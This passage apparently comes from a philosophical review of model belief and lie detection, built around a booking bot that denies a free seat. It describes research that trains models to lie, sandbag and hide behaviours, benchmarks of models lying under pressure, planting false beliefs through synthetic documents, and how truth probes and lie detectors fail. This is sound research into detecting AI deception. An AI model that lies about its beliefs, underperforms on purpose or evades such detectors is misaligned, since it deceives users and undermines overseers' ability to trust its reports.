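Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether a model has internal representations of the world and dispositions to act. They consider five conditions on the representations. In the case of the booking bot, these would require the following of an internal state that represents the free seat:

- It carries information, so it differs depending on whether a seat is free.
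- It affects what the bot does.
- It takes part in ordinary reasoning. For example, together with the fact that only one seat is left, it leads the bot to conclude that a couple cannot travel together.
- Its structure mirrors what it represents, so that the states for rows 30 and 31 are related somewhat as the rows are.
- It arose through some process of selection, as training arguably is.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes an experiment that bears on the first two conditions. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play Othello and found that they could read from its internal activity whether a square held a black or a white piece. When they altered the activity to correspond to a white piece instead of a black one, the network made moves that suited a white piece.

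Such a representation may not be enough for belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that not all representational states are beliefs, even in creatures that have beliefs, and that beliefs have their own standards of correctness. Suppose the bot has an internal state that represents the flight as full when there is a free seat. The bot has made a mistake if this state is a belief, but not if it is only a supposition or a plan for what to tell the user.

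Interpretationists such as Dennett count a system as a believer if ascribing beliefs to it predicts its behaviour well enough, without requiring any particular internal state. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured how well such predictions work. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might need a test for kidney disease, games of Werewolf in which one player has a secret identity, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. They used 16 prompts for each case, three to elicit an estimate of how likely something was and thirteen to elicit a decision.

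Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For each decision, the probability of saying yes had to increase with z according to

$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{yes}) = α + β · \text{logit}(z)$, with $β > 0$,

where logit(x) is the logarithm of x/(1 − x). They inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did much worse for weaker models.

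Some of the prompts presented the same decision in different ways. A model might be told to act if the probability z was above one third, that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or that acting was a bet that would win 2 points or lose 1. In all three versions, the model should act when z is above 1/3. For the bet, this is because the expected gain, $2z − (1 − z)$, is positive exactly when $z > 1/3$. The strongest model used nearly the same threshold each time, but weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was described as a bet.

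Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that the models have beliefs. For our purposes, a more serious limitation is that the models had no evident reason to hide anything. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together, but a deceiver would falsify exactly this kind of answer. If a booking bot denied the free seat in all 16 answers, we would infer from this method that it believed the flight was full. We would also need to see what the bot did when it had a reason to use the truth, such as when staff asked it to book the seat.

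### Do failures or training explain the beliefs away?

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two common arguments against mental states in language models. One is that a model with a real ability should succeed at every task for which that ability is enough, so if it fails at some of them, we have less reason to credit its successes to the ability.

Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure can have other causes. Models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry", possibly because they receive the word as tokens such as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as individual letters. People make strange mistakes too, and many will tell you how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark without noticing that it was Noah's. The reply is fair, but it could be used to excuse almost any failure. Smolin and Wilder's results are more informative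 because they measure how consistent a model is. The argument from failures has some force against the weaker models they tested, and much less against the strongest.

The other argument is that we don't need beliefs to explain what a model says, because it is "just predicting the next token". This works only if the two explanations compete and the one based on prediction is better. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt both. We can explain why someone opened an umbrella by describing their nerve cells, but it is still true that they opened it because they thought it was raining. And because everything a model writes is a prediction of the next token, we can't use that fact to predict whether the booking bot will sell the seat to a member of staff. We can use the hypothesis that the bot knows about the seat. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the argument is stronger against a model's reports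 of conscious experience, which its training on human descriptions of experience may explain completely.

Grzankowski and colleagues themselves defend "modest inflationism", the view that we can cautiously ascribe the least demanding mental states to models. One candidate is what they call "F-belief", after the philosopher Jerry Fodor, an internal state that has true or false content and plays the causal role everyday psychology gives to belief. Someone who thinks that belief requires more, such as consciousness, could grant that a model has F-beliefs and still deny that it has beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that F-belief is a real, if thin, mental state. If they are right, the booking bot could have an internal state that contradicts its reply, even though it lacks much of what accompanies a belief in a person.

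### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation of truth, a mechanism by which the model marks a sentence as true or false and uses the mark to decide what to write. They propose four conditions, each of which a model can meet to varying degrees.

- **Accuracy.** The marks should mostly be right on subjects where we expect the model to know the answer, because beliefs should help to explain why it performs well. Accuracy is not enough, because on questions with agreed answers, the mark might really mean "easy to verify online" or "accepted by most Westerners".
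- **Coherence.** The model should mark a sentence and its negation differently and mark paraphrases alike, and the method should work for compound sentences too. We can test this without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it is either even or odd. This is not enough either, because "true in this story" can be just as coherent as "true".
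- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the marks should work for cities, numbers and airline seats. Otherwise we could not use it to find out what the model believes on a new subject. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement, and what counts as uniform will change as researchers' methods improve.
- **Use.** The marks should influence the model's output in the way beliefs do. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers change its mark for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false and it then recommends a newspaper, this is evidence that the model was using the mark.

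Use is the hardest condition to test because what a model does with a belief depends on its goals. An honest bot and a deceptive one both benefit from knowing about the seat, but they use the information differently. If researchers changed the deceptive bot's mark for "a seat is free" from true to false, it would still tell the user that the flight is full. They would have to look for an effect in something else the bot does, such as handling a booking for staff.

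When we write $B_b p$ or $K_b p$, we already assume that the bot meets some of these conditions.

| Condition | Does B, with the axioms of KD45, presuppose it? | Does K, with the axioms of S5, presuppose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No, the agent can be wrong about everything outside its own mind | Yes, the agent knows only truths |
| Coherence | Yes, perfectly | Yes, perfectly |
| Uniformity | Yes, one relation between worlds covers every subject | Yes, for the same reason |
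| Use | No | No |

Both operators therefore presuppose that the agent has a single, perfectly coherent view of everything the language can express. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it an open question how close any model comes to this. Neither operator requires the agent's beliefs to affect what it does, so Donald could count as a liar even though its belief played no part in choosing the lie. Functional belief, by contrast, must affect what the agent does.

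Axioms 4 and 5 add perfect self-knowledge, which is not among the four conditions. A model could meet all four to a high degree and still give wrong answers about its own beliefs.

### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers proposes a research programme called *propositional interpretability*, which would explain what an AI system does in terms of its attitudes to propositions, such as believing or wanting that something is the case. His central challenge is "thought logging". A thought logger would take the computational facts about a system, and perhaps facts about its environment, and produce a running list of its attitudes. For the booking bot, part of this list might read:

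- Judgement: there is a free seat on flight 12.
- Goal: the user believes that the flight is full.
- Action: I tell the user that the flight is full.

These are the three parts of a lie in the logic BIC. If the bot had made an honest mistake, the first line would be a belief that the flight is full, and the second would probably be a goal of informing the user.

The log has to include both the attitude and the whole proposition. If we know only that the concepts "seat" and "free" are active, we can't tell whether the bot represents that there is a free seat or that there isn't. We also need the attitude to tell whether the bot believes that the flight is full or wants the user to believe it. Chalmers distinguishes dispositional attitudes, which a network stores in its weights, from occurrent ones, which are active at a particular moment. A bot might store a belief about the airline's refund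 rules in its weights, but its judgement about whether a seat is free today has to come from the current conversation.

Chalmers avoids the dispute about whether machines have minds by allowing the log to contain "generalized" attitudes, which don't require a mind. Even a thermostat has these, since it represents the temperature and has a target. He can then set aside whether such attitudes are *real* beliefs, which he thinks is partly a question about words. But before using the log to accuse a bot of lying, we would have to decide whether a generalized belief is enough for a lie.

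Current methods are far from producing such a log. A probe usually tests for a proposition that researchers chose in advance, and they need to know the correct answers to train it. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into millions of simpler features, are better at finding concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge than at finding complete propositions. Many models write out their reasoning in sentences, but the written reasoning can misrepresent the reasons for their answers. Chalmers also finds that most of these methods don't clearly extend from beliefs to goals, which a log would have to include for researchers to tell a lie from a mistake.

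### The network, the conversation and the character

All of this assumes we know what would hold the beliefs. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds suggest we think of a chatbot as playing a character. More precisely, the model maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and narrows the range as the conversation continues. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) gives a reason for this. People with very different beliefs wrote a model's training text, so the model does not start out committed to any particular set of beliefs. The prompt then limits what its hypothetical author could believe.

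Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare several candidates for what would hold a language model's beliefs. One is the trained network, but its weights stay the same throughout a conversation, and it behaves very differently from one conversation to another. Another is the hardware, but one chip can process many conversations at once, and a conversation can move between data centres. Of these, they prefer the "virtual instance", the network as it runs in one conversation.

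The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that almost nothing connects one step of a conversation to the next except the transcript, so the speaker that seems to persist is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin answer that attention also carries internal states forward. In Llama 3 70B, a prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 connections to earlier positions. The internal states can include plans that aren't yet in the text. When researchers asked the model Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", they found an internal feature for "rabbit" that was active before Claude had written any of the second line. A model can therefore hold information during a conversation that isn't in the transcript, as it would have to if it were concealing a belief.

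What we count as the believer matters when a company switches to another network in the middle of a conversation. The new network cannot use the old one's internal states, so it reads the transcript and builds its own. Suppose the first network found a free seat but told the user that the flight was full, and the company does not pass on the lookup result. When the user asks again, the second network repeats that the flight is full. On Beckmann and Butlin's view, the second network is a new speaker making an honest mistake. Chalmers prefers to treat the whole conversation as one continuing individual, which on his view has lied and then forgotten the truth.

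Smolin and Wilder also found differences between conversations that use the same network. They had two models reason about the same case five times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. So one conversation may lead the booking bot to think a seat is probably free while another leads it to think the opposite, even if both began with the same prompt.

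A single conversation can also contain more than one character. Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" for a stable character with its own values, such as the helpful assistant that developers train a model to be. They distinguish personas from shallower roles. An assistant playing the villain Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model that has taken on the character more deeply does not. They take seriously the view that a new mind begins when a conversation moves from one persona to another. The alternative view is that the same mind continues with a changed personality, like Phineas Gage, a railway worker who remained the same person after an iron rod passed through his brain and altered his character.

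The role a model plays may change what it represents as true. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a pattern in a model's internal activity that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then gave the model a conversation in which a chatbot gradually came to describe itself as conscious. By the end, the pattern had reversed for questions about this topic but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the pattern swung back and forth as the model took each side. The pattern changed much less after stories that were clearly fiction.

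Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing roles and had not changed its beliefs. But Beckmann and Butlin report that when Sturgeon and colleagues had models play historical figures, the models' representations of truth stayed largely intact. We therefore can't assume that a model always keeps track of the truth while playing a role, or that it never does. It is harder to identify a believer distinct from the character when these representations change to fit the role than when they stay intact and can conflict with what the character says.

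### A model told to hide a seat

Suppose an airline manager gives a language model this instruction: "You are Max, a booking agent. Flight 12 has a free seat. Tell customers that the flight is full." A user asks about flight 12, and Max replies that it is full. Let n be the network, i this conversation, c the character Max, o the manager who operates the bot, and u the user. As before, p is "a seat is free".

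To describe the character, we also need an operator R, where $R φ$ means "according to the role, φ". We assume for now that the manager never writes that a seat is free when it isn't, and that users can learn about the seat only from the bot.

| Who might know | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Network | $¬K_n p ∧ ¬K_n ¬p$ | It does not know whether a seat is free |
| Conversation | $K_i p ∧ ¬K_u p ∧ K_i ¬K_u p$ | It knows that a seat is free and that the user does not know |
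| Character | $R(K_c p ∧ ¬K_u p ∧ K_c ¬K_u p)$ | It knows both of these things in the role |
| Operator | $K_o p ∧ ¬K_u p ∧ K_o ¬K_u p$ | She knows both of these things |

The network's weights are the same whether or not the flight has a free seat, so they give it no information about the seat. The conversation's local state includes the prompt, which guarantees that a seat is free. But this is only information-based knowledge, and a network that ignored the sentence would have it too. For the conversation to *believe* that a seat is free, it needs an internal state that meets Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions well enough. If it has one, and also intends the user to believe the reply, then it is lying:

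$B_i p ∧ I_i B_u ¬p ∧ C_{iu} ¬p$

The character's knowledge, by contrast, depends only on what the manager wrote. Suppose she uses the same prompt to test the bot when the flight is really full. Max still knows in the role that there is a free seat, so $R K_c p$ is true. By axiom T, applied within the role, so is $R p$. But $p$ itself is false, because what is true in a role need not be true in the world. Similarly, if Max lies in the role, it doesn't follow that anyone has really lied. An actor who plays a liar on stage doesn't deceive the audience, because they know they are watching a play. But the user doesn't know that Max is a role, and if he believes the reply, he really believes that the flight is full. If he has been deceived, we have to look for the deceiver outside the role.

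The manager is the obvious candidate for the liar. She believes a seat is free, intends users to believe it isn't, and uses the bot to tell them so. In BIC, her lie is $B_o p ∧ I_o B_u ¬p ∧ C_{ou} ¬p$. If she has never heard of this user, her knowledge and intention concern anyone who asks the bot. This explanation doesn't require the model to have beliefs.

It no longer works if the manager doesn't know about the seat. Suppose her instruction is instead: "Look up the flight. If only one seat is left, say that it is full." The bot looks up flight 12 and finds one seat. The manager has never checked this flight, so she has no belief about whether it has a free seat. The belief, if there is one, is in the conversation, while the intention to mislead may be only hers:

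$B_i p ∧ I_o B_u ¬p ∧ C_{iu} ¬p$

This isn't a lie in BIC, because the belief and the intention belong to different agents. We could treat the airline and its bot as one agent that has both. Or we could look for evidence that the conversation has its own intention, such as the bot making up an excuse that isn't in the manager's instruction when the user objects. Even this isn't conclusive. A model trained on many stories about dishonest salesmen could produce the same excuse because such a character would say it.

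## What do experiments show about whether a model believes the opposite of what it says?

Suppose a booking bot built on a language model says that flight 12 is full when a seat is free. The model may have failed to take in the seat data, it may be playing a character for whom the flight really is full, or it may believe that a seat is free and say the opposite. It is lying only in the last case, but the reply is the same in all three. To test for lying, researchers therefore need to establish what the model believes by some means other than the statement itself. For example, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its agents had falsely denied an action. Records could show that the agent had acted, but not what it believed when it denied doing so.

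Smith and colleagues considered detecting any statement that a model knows to be false, which is an easier target than strategic deception. They concluded that this has similar difficulties, because researchers still have to show that the model believes X when it says not-X. Anyone who shows this has already detected the lie, so a new detector can only be tested on lies that some other method can find.

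### Thirteen models with something to hide

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) try to meet this requirement in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute. They define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, whether or not the speaker intends to deceive. They also require the model to know that it is lying in the context where it lies, so a contrary belief that appears only in other conversations is not enough.

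Researchers often study lying by training a model to behave deceptively. But a model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may say it automatically without representing it as false. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven downloadable families of such models and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said.

- For three of the families, the developers had checked only that the deceptive behaviour occurred. One of these consists of models that do badly on tests unless the prompt contains a password. Its developers wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", which means underperforming on purpose.
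- Another family gives hints about a secret word that never appears in its training data. Such a model might have learned which hints to give without having any internal state that stands for the word.
- The best evidence came from models trained to assume that the user is of a particular gender and to deny it when asked. Yet on new questions, an earlier model of this kind that was supposed to think the user female still assumed a man 23% of the time.

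Some of these models may have believed the opposite of what they said. If a model did not, a detector that found no lie was right, and earlier studies counted its correct answer as a failure.

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models of their own. They started from two models that write out their reasoning before they answer, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and gave each up to seven hidden behaviours, one per copy. Two behaviours were assuming that the user is female and assuming that the user is male. Another was underperforming on maths questions in English but not in other languages. The remaining four included inventing citations about AI safety and giving flattering feedback to anyone who seemed to work at the AI company Anthropic. (One of the 14 combinations would not lie consistently, so they left it out.)

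They first wrote instructions that described the behaviour and told the model to deny it. The original model answered about 2,000 questions while following these instructions, and a second model made small corrections. They then removed the instructions and trained the model on the answers, including the reasoning, so that it would behave the same way without them.

When a user asked one of the finished models whether it thought the user was male or female, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female and that it should deny this. It then answered that it had no information about the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues kept an answer for their tests only if the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief.

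The model had trained on reasoning of this kind and might only be imitating it, so the researchers also gave the gender and maths models tasks in which the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. One was to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, where a woman writes *je suis allée* and a man *je suis allé*. The gender models based on Qwen 3.5 made the intended assumption in 60% of cases and those based on Qwen 3.6 in 78%, compared with 49% for the better of the earlier models. On 94% of new problems, such as a puzzle from a hedge-fund interview, the maths models reasoned about underperforming. Only six of the 13 models took these extra tests, so the written reasoning is the only evidence of belief for the other seven.

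The translation test measures something close to functional belief, because the model acts as though the user were a woman. It does not measure knowledge, since the model makes the same assumption about every user and is often wrong. But the model's lie is about its own state rather than the user. Let $g$ be "the user is female" and $m$ the model. When the model says it has no information about the user's gender, it implies $¬B_m g$. To believe that this is false, it must believe that it believes $g$, or $B_m B_m g$. In KD45 this follows from $B_m g$ by axiom 4, but in a trained network it may not, so the two formulas need separate evidence. The translations support $B_m g$, and the reasoning in which the model writes that it knows the user's gender supports $B_m B_m g$.

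### Four lie detectors

Cooney and colleagues tested four ways of detecting lies:

- A judge, the model GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the conversation and the written reasoning, but not any instructions to lie. It rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10, and 8 or more counts as a detection.
- The Apollo probe, a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025, is a simple classifier of the model's internal activity. It learns from activity recorded while the model completes statements of fact, sometimes under instructions to be honest and sometimes under instructions to deceive.
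- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the internal activity at the moment when the model answers "yes" or "no" to a follow-up question about whether it lied in its last message. It can therefore detect a lie even if the answer is a false "no".
- The unrelated-questions classifier, which Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses no internal activity. After the model has made its statement, researchers ask it 50 yes-or-no questions on other subjects, and the classifier looks for a pattern in the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no".

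The first test of the detectors used lies that models were prompted to tell. Thirty-one open-weight models, with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, answered trivia questions under a neutral prompt. Each model then answered the questions it had got right again, under one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and one of 64 that encouraged lying, for example by direct instruction, pressure or role-play. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between capability and detector performance of 0.41 to 0.71.

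The detectors other than the judge did much worse on the trained models. The table gives median results for prompted lies by the original Qwen models and for the models trained from them. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random lie higher than a random honest answer, so guessing also scores 0.5.

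| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models.

The Apollo probe scored 0.75 on the trained models because it still tended to give lies higher scores than honest answers. Its other score, 0.52, was close to guessing because the probe's threshold was in the wrong place. Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold so that the probe would flag only 1% of ordinary answers. A user of the probe would have the same problem, because they couldn't adjust the threshold using lies they hadn't yet identified.

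The researchers then gave the original models the gender instructions in a prompt instead, to test whether training had made the lies harder to detect. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still performed close to chance, so training cannot fully explain their poor results. The Apollo probe may have failed because it learned from false statements about the world, while these lies are about what the model itself knows. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted models, which suggests that training did cause its lower score on the trained ones.

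### Why the judge has an advantage

Cooney and colleagues counted an answer as a lie only if the model's written reasoning revealed the contrary belief, and the judge then looked for lies by reading that same reasoning. They acknowledge that this partly explains the judge's high score. Similarly, an airline inspector might select booking bots whose logs read "seat free, tell the customer it's full" and then test how well a colleague can identify lying bots from their logs. The test would leave out any bot that lied without writing down its belief.

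The selection helps the two probes and the unrelated questions much less, because they don't read the reasoning. Their results probably better indicate how well they would do on a model whose reasoning didn't reveal what it was hiding. The judge's result applies to models that reason openly about what they are hiding, and nobody had told these models to keep that out of their reasoning. The judge also scored well below perfect, though some of its errors may be correct answers to mislabelled examples, since reasoning that expresses a belief is only probable evidence that the model holds it.

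Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope, which they consider plausible, is that a detector can be one useful tool among several in an investigation, even if it picks up general misbehaviour rather than lying specifically. The strong hope, which they consider far out of reach, is that a detector can support a claim such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has goal G". Even on prompted lies by GLM 5.1, the best detector that read a single layer of the model's activity had a balanced accuracy of only 0.91. If it caught 91% of lies and passed 91% of honest statements, and one statement in a hundred was a lie, only about 9% of the statements it flagged would be lies.

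Lies might be even harder to detect in real cases. The 13 models come from two closely related original models, they learned to lie from transcripts, and nobody trained them to evade the detectors.

### Asking again without the pressure

A simpler way to find out what a model believes is to ask it when it has no reason to lie. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief as the answer it gives when it is under no pressure to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable statement, such as one about the US poverty rate in 2020. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact. Neutral prompts ask about the same fact three times, with two additional indirect questions for yes-or-no statements. If the neutral answers disagree, the model counts as having no belief about that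 fact, so it cannot count as lying.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models that were current in early 2025. Under pressure, Grok 2 contradicted the answer it gave when asked neutrally in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. No model whose results they break down was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases, since models also often evaded the question or had no consistent belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). A test that counted only false statements would not have separated these two trends.

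This is a notion of belief, not knowledge, because a model can be sincere and wrong. It is narrower than functional belief because the only evidence is answers to questions. Like Smolin and Wilder's method, it would therefore conclude that a bot that always denied the free seat believed its denial. The method also assumes that the model holds the same belief in the neutral and pressured conversations. If playing a character changes what the model represents as true, it may believe different things in the two conversations and lie in neither. Cooney and colleagues make the same point about their own prompted lies, which they use mainly to compare detectors.

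Ren and colleagues checked some of their results by asking GPT-4o afterwards whether it had told the truth, using a prompt meant to remove the pressure. Its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of the cases they had classed as honest or as lies. They wrote situations, such as press statements and grant proposals, in which a false statement could plausibly deceive someone, but they did not check whether the model intended to mislead.

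One kind of MASK example closely resembles the case of Max, the character whose instructions include the free seat. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the system prompt in these examples gives the model facts privately and encourages it to tell the user something different. These examples include no neutral questions, because the facts are already in the prompt. In effect, they substitute something like information-based knowledge for belief, on the assumption that the model believes what it has been told.

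### Does a model believe what its prompt says?

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how deeply a model believes a false statement that researchers have planted in it. It used 24 false statements, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and compared three ways of planting them. The researchers gave the model a persuasive system prompt chosen from 20, edited its weights directly, or trained it on 40,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the statement as true.

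Researchers looked for three signs that a model believes a statement: it uses the statement in other tasks, it keeps to the statement when challenged, and its internal activity resembles its activity for real facts. For example, a model that believes bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F should use the higher figure when it writes code for a smart oven or estimates a bakery's maintenance costs. These tasks test functional belief. The challenges included a prompt telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should say what it actually believed, and a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions.

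The system prompt and the documents both led the model, Llama 3.3 70B, to use most of the false statements in other tasks, while editing the weights directly mostly failed. When challenged, the prompted model often abandoned the statement, but the model trained on documents usually kept to it and sometimes tried to persuade its challenger. The document-trained model's beliefs were weakest when the statement was absurd. For example, it used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified the law as false when asked to find errors in a text.

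Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting doesn't produce genuine belief, but not all of their measurements support this. A standard truth probe, trained on ordinary true and false statements, classified most of the planted statements as true and the corresponding real facts as false, even when the planted statements came only from a prompt. Giving way in a debate also may not show a lack of belief, because the opponent was right and McCarthy's criteria require beliefs to change reasonably in response to new information. A model that defends a false statement against good arguments may hold it more firmly without believing it in any fuller sense.

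They also trained a stricter probe to separate planted falsehoods from real facts. It succeeded for most statements but failed for the most plausible falsehoods planted by documents, including all those about events after the model's training data ended. As they point out, even when a probe can tell the two apart, this doesn't show that the model disbelieves the planted statements. The probe may be responding to a quirk of the artificial documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

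*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a model trained to treat facts listed in its prompt like facts from training documents. This worked somewhat better than an ordinary prompt, but when repeatedly challenged, the model still abandoned the facts more readily than models trained on the documents.

The booking bot is an easier case, because a free seat on flight 12 is plausible and contradicts nothing the model learned in training. If the bot books that seat when a staff member asks for a booking, it passes the first of Slocum and colleagues' three tests. But if the bot agrees with a customer who insists the flight is full, we can't tell whether it is lying, is deferring to the customer or has changed its mind.

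### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

Some false answers come from a failure to retrieve the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge in a way that can reveal this. For each question, they collect right answers and plausible wrong ones, give every answer a score using information from the model, and compare each right answer with each wrong one. The model's degree of knowledge is

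$K_q = \dfrac{\text{pairs in which the right answer has the higher score}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$

(Here $K_q$ is a number between 0 and 1, not the epistemic operator.) The score can be external, such as the probability that the model will produce the answer, or that it will reply "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also be internal, computed by a probe that reads the model's activity as it processes the question and answer. A model has *hidden knowledge* if an internal score ranks the answers better than any external score.

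In one example, Gemma 2 9B was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Pairing each of the two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs.

| Score | Pairs ranked correctly | Highest-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of producing the answer | 3 of 8 | BMW |
| The same, adjusted for length | 2 of 8 | BMW |
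| Probability of calling the answer true | 5 of 8 | "BMW Group" and "Volvo Buses" tie |
| Probe of internal activity | 8 of 8 | Volvo Buses |

Gemma never produced the answer "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues found the same pattern in 9% of about 1,700 questions put to three models. The probe scored the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. On average, the internal score was 40% higher than the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B.

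"Perfect" knowledge on this definition can be fragile. In the example, the probe put all eight pairs in the right order, but it estimated only an 8.0% chance that the right answer, "Volvo", was correct, compared with 6.5% for the wrong answer, "BMW Group". The definition also doesn't require the model to know related facts, such as that the B58 carries passengers.

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge relative to a scoring method, so what they call knowledge resembles algorithmic knowledge. But a model cannot use the researchers' probe, although it can use the "True" score if someone asks it to check an answer. Hidden knowledge therefore shows that information about the right answer is present in the model, but not that the model can use it. It also doesn't show that the model is withholding anything, because calling a bus a BMW serves no evident goal. To distinguish a lie from a failed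 retrieval, we would again have to vary the wording of the question separately from the model's reasons for hiding the answer.

### What do truth probes read?

Azaria and Mitchell helped start this line of work in 2023 with a paper on classifiers that use a model's internal activity to tell true statements from false ones. Researchers later trained probes to detect deception. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probes caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues later found a discrepancy in the published code that set the threshold for flagging an answer. When they corrected it, the figure fell to 73.2%.

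A probe's training examples largely determine what it detects. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes on models playing characters that contradict established facts. It identifies training data as the biggest difference between the probes, and notes that some presented as deception detectors had in effect learned to detect lies. A truth probe trained on statements without conversational formatting could have trouble with chat.

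Another problem is that a probe trained only on honest answers may learn to predict the model's words instead of the truth, since the two match in an honest model. For example, whenever a seat is free, an honest booking bot is about to say "free", so a probe trained on that bot could be detecting either fact. If we then use the probe on a bot that says "full" when a seat is free, it may wrongly indicate that there is no seat because it is detecting what the bot is about to say.

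*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. Truth probes trained only on cases where the model complied had an AUROC near zero on deceptive answers. Guessing scores 0.5, so these probes got almost every comparison backwards. Probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive cases scored 1.000 at the same layer, even on a model that had learned from rewards to answer falsely in every trial of one kind. The information about the true answer was still there, but the first probes had picked up something else.

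This result rules out ignorance as the reason for the model's false answers. It comes close to showing information-based knowledge, but the correlation is statistical rather than guaranteed. Reading the truth with a probe also doesn't show that the model *uses* it, as Herrmann and Levinstein require for belief. The denying bot that loads the seat data and then prints a fixed text doesn't use the data, yet a probe of its memory would also score 1.000.

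### Do models know what they believe?

Several of these methods rely on the model's reports about itself, such as its answer when researchers ask whether it lied. The logics of lying make the stronger assumption that an agent is always right about its own beliefs. In BIC, this assumption is why every liar believes it is lying.

Current models lack some basic knowledge about themselves. *LLMs don’t know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) found that, without a system prompt, leading models could name their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their version. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, rated its own capabilities at about the same level as the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rated its own. The models' estimates hardly changed when they could test themselves with code and web access.

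These are facts about a model's identity and abilities, and a model could be wrong about them while being right about its present beliefs. People have a special way of learning about their own current mental states, which philosophers call *privileged access*. As *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains, other people can only infer from your expression or words that you are hungry, but you have another way of knowing. So a model's correct report is not enough to show introspection if an observer could have worked out the same thing.

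*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, counts a process as introspection only if it gives information about a model's internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. The paper applies this definition to temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each next token. A model can often correctly classify its temperature as high or low after writing a sentence. But a different model can do this just as well from the prompt and the sentence, so it is not introspection under the paper's definition.

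Other tests give conflicting results. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. This suggests that the first model had information the records lacked. But when researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

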